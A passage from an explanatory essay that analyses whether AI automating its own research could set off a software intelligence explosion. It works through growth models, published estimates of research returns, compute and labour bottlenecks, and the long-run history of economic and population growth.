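Another weakness is that the step L = C × A measures the number of AI researchers but not how good they are. Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more.

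Tadepalli is more doubtful that a large number of researchers can make up for a lack of ability. If it always could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, all of which have to be done. Better AI can perform a larger share of the tasks (capability), or perform the ones it can already do with less computing power (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that only humans can do still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but a fixed stock of chips has to be divided among them.

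An explosion in this model requires two kinds of returns to be above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output. A surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. However, AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share that only humans can do shrinks fast enough.

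Ord's lower bound and Tadepalli's stricter condition are compatible because they apply to different stages. Once AI can do all the research as well as people can, further gains in intelligence can only add to the labour explosion. Until then, an r above 1 for efficiency isn't enough.

### Loops that take time

Jones's equation and the toy model both treat progress as continuous. In the toy model, each improvement takes effect at once and AI researchers can split up their work without limit. One AI researcher needs a month to write a paper, but in the explosive case the fourth doubling takes only 0.8 months. By the twentieth, about half a million AI researchers would have to write some 4,400 papers in six hours, with around 118 of them sharing each paper.

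Ord therefore models the loop as a sequence of separate steps, each of which has a generation time and adds something to the level of technology. He proves that the result is a mathematical singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the level of technology rises without bound as the steps continue. Any finite number of finite improvements adds up to a finite amount, so reaching infinity by a certain date requires infinitely many steps before then.

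For this to happen, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. If successive trips take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total eventually exceeds any number of years, and there is no singularity. The size of the improvements hardly matters. Adding a single unit of ability per trip is enough to reach infinity when generation times halve, but even astronomically large improvements on every trip are not enough with the slower sequence.

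Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a loop in 1985. Suppose AIs do the research that keeps Moore's law going, and run on the chips they improve. If they take two years to double the chips' speed, they then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. The example leaves out the growing difficulty of the research and the time it takes to manufacture the chips.

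Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, so a true singularity is unlikely too. But growth can be faster than exponential without one. Suppose that in the toy model every paper takes a full month and improvements come into use only at the end of each month, so the generation time is fixed. At eight months, when the continuous version reaches infinity, there are 128 AI researchers. There are 512 at nine months, 4,096 at ten, about 131,000 at eleven and more than 33 million at twelve. The number doubles twice in the ninth month, then three, five and eight times in the next three months. It never becomes infinite, but its growth keeps accelerating because r is above 1.

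This makes the threshold r = 1 more robust than the singularity it is supposed to produce. With steps of fixed length, returns above 1 still cause acceleration, but the curve never becomes vertical. Steady acceleration in data therefore wouldn't show that growth is hyperbolic. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued it would never reach infinity.

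The stepwise version of the toy model is still generous, since it lets a single round of research bring a 256-fold improvement. If each generation could improve on the last only by some fixed percentage, acceleration would end once generation times stopped shrinking. Ord finds this plausible and sketches a path in which growth speeds up while AI takes over the research and shortens the loop, continues for a time as a very fast exponential, and finally levels off as the technology approaches its limits. Burtsev's model has a similar cap. However much research an organisation does, a small extra gain can multiply only by a limited factor per development cycle, so beyond some point only a shorter cycle can speed up the amplification.

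It is unclear how short the cycle can become. Training the most powerful models takes months, but Forethought argues that this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a training run could take a third of the time and still use ten times the effective computing power. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of work on self-improving AI, cautions that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that the cost of checking new systems may rise. Developers could keep shortening their training runs for several generations, but Ord seems right that each kind of loop has some minimum duration.

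### From a faster year to a takeoff within days

AI could compress years of progress into a shorter time even if r doesn't exceed 1. Suppose automation makes AI research ten times as fast, so that software efficiency doubles in one month instead of ten, and that r is only 0.7. Growth then slows from the first doubling onwards, but efficiency still doubles about five and a half times in the first year, which would have taken more than four years at the old pace. Progress slows to its old rate after just over two years, and by then the software is about 200 times as efficient. An r below 1 limits how long the compression lasts, but the size of the initial speed-up depends on how much research labour AI adds and how well that labour can work in parallel.

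A sustained software intelligence explosion needs r to stay above 1. Every thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, so improving by several orders of magnitude on the same chips would take dozens. Growth theory doesn't rule this out, since falling research productivity is already part of the equation that produces the acceleration. But the theory doesn't make such an explosion likely, because it doesn't determine the value of r or how long r would stay above 1. Ord's result removes the infinity but still allows acceleration over a very wide range.

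A takeoff within days is harder to derive from the equation. Even with r = 3 and a first doubling that takes a month, the first eight doublings take 79 days. The continuous formula then fits all later doublings, however many there are, into the next two days. To follow that curve for even a few generations, AI systems would have to design, train and test each successor within hours. Otherwise, a single generation would have to deliver most of the improvement.

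## Estimates of whether AI research can outrun its own difficulty

Researchers usually estimate r with a simple division. When a technology and the effort behind it both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that:

r = growth rate of the technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate r for language models. Each year, better software cuts the computing power (compute) needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.6 times a year and staff 1.2 times, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 1.3. But OpenAI's researchers also use compute to run experiments, and the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold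 a year. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, then effort doubled about 1.7 times a year and r falls to 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

### Chess, vision and language

Most estimates measure progress by software efficiency, meaning how much less compute a program needs to reach the same performance. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converts the chess engine Stockfish's ratings from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency, treating a gain of about 99 Elo points as equivalent to a doubling of computing speed.

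Image recognition and language models have no such detailed record, so researchers use average rates of improvement. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort, while Tadepalli used staff growth at leading AI companies. Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates, including one for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden, who wrote Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The table adds a figure of 0.96, which follows from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI.

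| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, effort from papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, effort from papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, effort from OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none |
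| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models, effort from staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges extend both well below 1 and above it. Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), uses 1.25 for software, but with roughly tenfold uncertainty about how fast improvements get harder to find.

Small differences in r have large effects over many doublings. Suppose r stays constant and AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. By the time efficiency has grown a thousandfold, progress is about 26 times as fast as at the start if r is 1.89, but only 1.6 times as fast if r is 1.07. If r is 0.83, progress has slowed to a quarter of its original pace. An r slightly above 1 would therefore meet the formal condition for an explosion, but progress would not speed up dramatically for a long time.

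*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates a larger effect. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Using Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else holds research back.

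### What counts as effort and what counts as progress

Counting the wrong researchers can bias r in either direction. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the work that went into them. A count of OpenAI's employees leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that staff and compute have grown more slowly in academia than at the companies. If so, including academia would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. But a count of papers also leaves out the growth of compute for experiments, and including that would lower r.

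Erdil and colleagues describe a similar problem in chess. One could count only the people working on the best engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts near zero, so it gives a lower r.

The measures of progress disagree even more. Tadepalli compares four estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient. The highest, based on the falling price of running openly available models, is 3.2-fold a year. The lowest, about 9 percent a year, comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model. The lowest estimate counts only the remaining factor of 2.6, which also applies to small models. Dividing each estimate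 by the same growth in staff gives an r of about 1.4 for the highest and about 0.1 for the lowest.

Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency improvement, so they also had to assume that the rate was constant. They think the evidence for this assumption is weak, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may have sped up progress.

Dividing one growth rate by another also assumes that effort causes the progress. Erdil and colleagues tested this on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy. They estimated r at 0.25, not far from the earlier 0.32. But research effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that 66 years of data were only about as informative as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. They could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical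 significance, that measured effort had no influence on productivity. It would be strange if research did nothing for productivity, so total spending is more likely a crude measure of the research that matters. Counts of AI papers may also be a crude measure.

### When more researchers share the same computers

Most of these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity. In a software intelligence explosion, however, AI labour grows enormously as software becomes more efficient, while the supply of chips on which researchers test their ideas stays fixed.

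How much this matters depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. In a bakery, bakers and mixers are substitutes, because extra bakers can knead dough by hand. But every loaf needs time in an oven, so once the ovens are full, more bakers won't produce more bread, which makes bakers and ovens complements. In AI research, better thinking might replace most experiments by picking out the few worth running, or every idea might need compute to test it.

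Economists measure how easily compute can replace workers by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 2, companies will use four times as much compute per worker. With an elasticity of 0, they can't replace any workers, so the ratio stays the same. The two inputs are called substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

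Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, their pay, the price of renting suitable chips and the amount of compute used for research. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

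Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of their costs fell. If the two were complements, the companies would have spent a growing share on people to keep up with the cheap compute.

Their second calculation replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean perfect complements. Compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as one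 would expect if their researchers could not do without them.

These results have opposite implications for an explosion. If labour and compute are substitutes, the usual condition applies: r has to exceed 1. If they are complements, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can raise useful research effort only up to a ceiling. Progress slows as effort nears that ceiling, because improvements keep getting harder to find. It could keep accelerating only if improvements became easier to find, but then a fixed team of humans could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

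The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu's only source for the split between research and training compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the side of complements. They also note that if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely.

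### Why the estimates may need dividing by three

Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which the elasticity is exactly 1. More labour always helps, so there is no ceiling, but it helps less and less if compute stays fixed. How quickly the benefit shrinks depends on the weight of each input, which they infer from spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 700 million dollars on salaries and a billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59 percent. When they count only research staff, include stock-based pay and use a broader definition of research, that share rises to about 75 percent. They settle on a compute share of two thirds.

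With these weights, useful effort is proportional to compute to the power of 2/3 times labour to the power of 1/3. Doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips multiplies effort by the cube root of 2, an increase of only 26 percent. Doubling effort takes eight times as many researchers. For an explosion on fixed hardware, the number to compare with 1 is therefore r divided by three.

With the correction, all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below the threshold. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one based on OpenAI's own growth from 0.96 to 0.32. Most of the published estimates allow an explosion if left uncorrected, but if the correction applies, an explosion requires an uncorrected r above 3, which only the upper ends of a few ranges exceed.

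The correction is no more certain than the estimates it corrects. A company's spending shares show how useful each input is only if markets are competitive and the company spends its money well. The shares also come from a single year. The correction's largest assumption is that more efficient software does not make experiments cheaper.

### Can algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on the software explosion, disputes that assumption in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then both double, so no fixed input holds research back. If he is right, the threefold cut disappears and the elasticity hardly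 matters.

The reply works only if experiments on models of a given ability remain informative as the best models become more capable. If researchers must test each idea near the frontier, more efficient algorithms don't help, because they make the experiments and the frontier models more powerful in the same proportion. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. They already do this to some extent. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers can predict some features of large models from very small ones, though they may learn little from small experiments about which methods work at much larger scales.

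Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports less encouraging research from the University of Chicago, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. The retraining study that Tadepalli cites is consistent with this. Nearly all of the efficiency gain it accounted for came from changes that depend on scale, so a researcher testing only small models would have seen little of the benefit. This doesn't rule out better extrapolation, but it makes it harder to assume that AI researchers could manage with small experiments.

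Davidson also points to the past decade, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which progress depends only on the worldwide number of large experiments. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, which may have kept up their own experiments by spending more. The number of researchers also grew, which may have made up for part of the loss.

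### How high is the ceiling?

If labour and compute are complements, there is a limit to how much extra research labour can speed up AI progress, though it might be too high to matter much. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that it would be low. One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, and they thought that a similar value in AI research would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that, if labour and compute matter equally today, an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit AI progress to roughly six times its present speed, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were. With an elasticity of 0.83, the limit would be 32 times.

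A commenter on Davidson's post objected that such calculations assume neither input is already the bottleneck. The commenter imagined a company with today's compute but only one employee, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal researcher. The same formula, applied with equal weights, would predict that even billions of superintelligent researchers could make this company only a few times as fast. That is absurd, because real AI companies with ordinary human staff are already much faster than that.

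The objection shows that the result depends heavily on the weights. The table applies the formula to different assumptions about how much compute matters now, measured as the percentage increase in the speed of progress if compute rose by 1 percent. The 0.5 column corresponds to Davidson's calculation.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if compute's weight is 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
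| 0.5 | 10 times today's speed | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.71 | about 320 times | 6 times | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.83 | 100,000 times | 32 times | 8 times | 1.7 times |

With an elasticity of 0.71, the ceiling can be anything from 1.3 to 320 times today's speed, depending on today's weights, which are hard to measure. AI companies pay top researchers very well and spend heavily on compute, which suggests that both are still useful, so the values in the first and last columns seem unlikely. If Ho and Whitfill are right about the two thirds, the ceiling is lower than Davidson supposed.

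The same commenter offered a historical argument against strong complementarity. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, but the human labour devoted to frontier research has grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should now be so scarce that extra compute is nearly worthless, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Instead, that share has grown. This is a strong argument against a low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute, and it agrees with Whitfill and Wu's first calculation. But it doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown nearly as much.

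Davidson gives further reasons why estimates from factories may mislead. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, while AIs doing research could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that if every employee were as good as the company's best, progress would be six times as fast. Davidson thinks it implausible that the speed-up is capped below tenfold, mainly after talking to researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as designing better experiments and stopping failed ones early. Both the survey answers and this judgement are informed guesses. Davidson defines a software explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude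 in effective training compute within a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent.

A ceiling of six or thirty would prevent a sustained explosion but still allow compressed progress, at least until the growing difficulty of the research began to slow it. The compute bottleneck is therefore a serious objection to growth over many orders of magnitude on fixed chips, but a much weaker objection to a few years of very fast progress.

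### Data and waiting time

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around the problem by letting models attempt tasks and learn from automatic checks of the results. AI research suits this approach, since an AI system can change a training method and measure what happens. Biology suits it less well, because results may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work. An explosion might therefore make AI systems much better at AI research before it made them much better at other sciences.

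Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that data won't become a bottleneck, because most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as adding more data. That may hold where some data already exist, but it is less reassuring where nobody has recorded the relevant experience.

Waiting for training runs to finish could also slow progress. Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much improvement this could bring.

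### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour may become the scarce input. Suppose research consists of ten equally demanding tasks, and AI takes over nine of them and does them instantly. All the human researchers can then move to the tenth task, which makes research as a whole ten times as fast. Further improvements in AI at the other nine tasks would not speed it up any more.

Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some activities become more productive, the ones that don't improve take up a growing share of total cost and eventually determine the overall pace of growth. Tadepalli traces its use in this debate to a 2019 chapter by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who therefore stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth. A 2026 working paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, subtitled "How weak links tame the growth explosion",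 applies a similar model to past automation and future AI.

Another elasticity of substitution, this one between tasks, determines how tightly the remaining tasks limit research. The elasticity is 0 if researchers need all tasks in fixed proportions. It is higher if a lot of extra work on one task can partly make up for less work on another. The table uses the formula from Tadepalli's model to show how much research a fixed human staff could produce with unlimited AI labour, relative to what it would produce alone.

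| Share of tasks AI can do | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | about 6 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

In both columns, the last few tasks make an enormous difference. If humans always had to do 1 percent of the work, growth would eventually slow, however good AI became at the rest. But research could still speed up a hundredfold or more before then, if compute allowed it. Human-only tasks would rule out an endless explosion if their share of the work stopped shrinking or, in Tadepalli's model, shrank too slowly. Chan and colleagues cite modelling of software and hardware together in which fast enough automation could in principle set off an explosion despite such tasks. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

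### Two conditions and a coin toss

Tadepalli tries to measure how fast AI labour becomes cheaper and how fast the human share of the work shrinks. As growth theory showed, efficiency and capability both need returns above 1 for an intelligence explosion in this model.

Tadepalli calculates the efficiency returns as described at the start of this section, dividing the average of the four estimates of efficiency growth by the growth of staff. The average gives half the weight to the estimate based on the price of running models. The result is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep growth steady.

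Estimating the capability returns takes more steps, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the best systems complete with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then estimates how working time is spread over tasks of different lengths, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do. Finally, Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in horizons to better software and assumes an elasticity between tasks of 0.61. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

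The evidence for this apparently comfortable margin is thin. Tadepalli estimated how much work consists of long tasks from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. When Tadepalli also included tasks of between one and four hours, the estimated share of work automated by each doubling fell from 60 to about 30 percent, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Nobody has estimated the elasticity for AI research, so the value of 0.61 comes from *GATE*. Setting it to 0 would also reduce the returns to about 1.4, and making both changes would reduce them to about 0.5.

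To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with random values for six inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle.

The 49 percent is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, which Tadepalli warns is not the probability of one. The simulations draw their inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would change the result. For instance, leaving out the lowest of the four estimates of efficiency growth would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. The share of simulations with an explosion ranges from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 percent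 in the fifth with the fastest. Because efficiency growth is poorly measured and the result depends so heavily on it, the 49 percent reflects the state of the data more than the likelihood of an explosion.

The simulations also assume that the model is correct, and Tadepalli left out compute for experiments, including only the compute that runs the AI researchers. If experiment compute made up two thirds of research effort, the efficiency returns would fall to about 0.8, and holding that compute fixed would cut them by a further factor of three, to less than 0.3. Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The model counts AI systems that are far better than the best humans at judging what to research only as a gain in efficiency, and it never allows full automation. The 49 percent is best understood as an estimate of whether AI labour could replace human labour fast enough if experiments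 were no obstacle, which present evidence does not settle.

The measured values of r are compatible with a software explosion but provide little support for one, so diminishing returns don't rule it out. The fixed supply of compute is a stronger reason to doubt that growth could continue over many orders of magnitude. How strong a reason depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

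### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing records and would now learn more from experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. This would directly measure how far good ideas can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity of substitution.

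Another proposal is to take algorithms that work well in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If most still worked well, compute would be less of a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill also want to vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems might learn to produce better data themselves.

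Some of the missing information already exists inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Tadepalli would give priority to measuring the efficiency of the best models, since knowing that rate alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in the simulations. The most informative test would show whether small experiments predict what works at the frontier. It is also the hardest to arrange, because it requires a training run at the frontier, and only a few companies have enough compute for that.

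## The long record of economic growth: steady or accelerating?

Estimates of r are based on a decade or two of data about software. The record of economic growth is far longer, and both sides of the debate appeal to it. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through both electrification and the spread of computers, so a sudden acceleration caused by AI would be a sharp break from that trend. Over thousands of years, however, growth has sped up enormously.

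### Two patterns in one history

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, discusses both steady and accelerating growth. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years. Growth in gross world product, the total output of the world economy, has instead accelerated over the long run. The table gives average growth rates calculated from Roodman's estimates.

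| Period | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005 percent | about 15,000 years |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 0.07 percent | about 950 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04 percent | about 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 percent | about 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31 percent | about 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4 percent | about 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 percent | about 39 years |
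| 1950–1973 | 4.9 percent | about 15 years |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4 percent | about 21 years |

If AI raised world economic growth tenfold, to more than 30 percent a year, no increase since 1870 would be comparable. But growth between 1950 and 2019 was about twelve times as fast as between 1500 and 1820. An economist in 1820 who extrapolated from the previous three centuries would have ruled out modern growth rates. Whether AI would break the historical pattern or continue it therefore depends on the period chosen. However, the earlier increase took well over a century, so it is a precedent for the size of the change but not its speed.

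The two patterns also describe different quantities. Before 1820, almost all growth in output came from population growth. By Roodman's estimates, average income rose only from 400 to 712 dollars a year (in 1990 prices) over nearly 12,000 years, while the population rose from 4 million to about a billion. Modern figures for world growth include poorer countries catching up with richer ones, which they can do only once. Population growth is slowing too, so a forecaster who looked only at recent trends would expect world growth to settle at 2.5 percent a year or less this century.

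The steady growth of the richest countries is harder to explain. Jones's equation can produce steady economic growth from a steadily growing population, but American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. The United States kept up its economic growth by greatly increasing its research effort, which can't go on forever if the researchers are all human. The 2 percent growth rate is therefore unlikely to be a law, and growth could speed up or slow down.

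### More people, more ideas, more food

The best-known explanation of the long acceleration is a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). It combines two older ideas. Thomas Malthus thought the food supply limited the population. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

The loop has three steps. First, each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and technology improves at twice the rate:

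growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is the research productivity of one person. Second, better technology produces more food from the same land. Third, people respond to the extra food by having more surviving children, until income per person falls back to its old level. How many more people the land can feed depends on how much land matters in production. If its share is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people. Putting the steps together gives:

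growth rate of population = (g ÷ land's share) × population

In hyperbolic growth, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. Kremer's figures for world population fit this pattern fairly well. The population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC and was growing by 0.005 percent a year. It was 170 million in AD 1, growing by 0.06 percent a year; 900 million in 1800, growing by 0.6 percent; and 3 billion in 1960, growing by 2 percent. Over the whole record, growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people.

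Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated independently of population. To match the historical record, such a model would need a doubling of technology to make technological growth eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up anywhere near that much. This is evidence that the acceleration depended on population growth and not on better tools alone.

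Kremer's model can also be tested on populations that rising seas cut off from each other for thousands of years after the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC. The model predicts that larger regions would have made faster progress because they started with more people. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36, and mainland Australia 0.03. Tasmania had roughly the same density as Australia but simpler technology, and lacked even the boomerang. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in this order by luck is 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but four regions is a very small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

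The loop broke at its third step. Ideas continued to raise output, but the extra output no longer produced a proportionate number of new inventors. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so as technology sped up, births could no longer keep pace and income per person began to rise. Richer families had more surviving children at low incomes but fewer at high incomes, partly because wages made parents' time more valuable and partly because parents spent more on each child's education.

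### Infinity on Friday the thirteenth

In November 1960, von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years, and forecast that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population growth peaked soon after the forecast, in the 1960s.

The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The prediction had a stated margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the catastrophe and wanted to discuss how a society might regulate its own population.

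The formula nevertheless worked for longer than one might expect. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the formula's prediction. The table compares the formula with the estimates that Roodman uses.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
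| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2019 | 23 billion | 7.6 billion |

The formula's failure showed up late in the total population. During the 1980s the population grew by 1.8 percent a year, while the formula required more than 2 percent, but growth in earlier decades had put the total far enough ahead to stay above the curve. Anyone who checked only whether the latest total was near the curve would have kept trusting the formula long after families had changed the behaviour it depended on. Its good fit to two thousand years of data could not reveal the problem, because the data came from before that change.

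Thorstad's warning against projecting such growth forward is fair, but it doesn't show when a different loop would stop. Population growth slowed because richer parents chose to have fewer children, but companies don't usually buy fewer computers as they get richer. Something else would have to stop a loop that runs through AI, such as a limited supply of chips or the difficulty of the research.

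### One curve or a few jumps?

Economic growth could have accelerated all along, as in Kremer's model, or its rate could have jumped a few times and stayed steady in between. Hanson takes the second view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, later revised). In his preferred model, the economy has had three growth modes, each with its own doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
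|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. Hanson attributes this to a slow transition from farming to industry, in which the two complement each other and farming slows the growth of industry. Even with this slow transition, his model implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year around 2020, while Roodman's figures show average growth of about 3.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2019.

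Each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If another transition brought a similar increase, the economy would double about every one to two weeks, and Hanson thought this could happen within a century. A later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, is slightly more cautious and suggests an economy that doubles every month or faster, after a changeover lasting less than five years. These forecasts are startling, and they rest on only three past accelerations, one of which is the step from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters.

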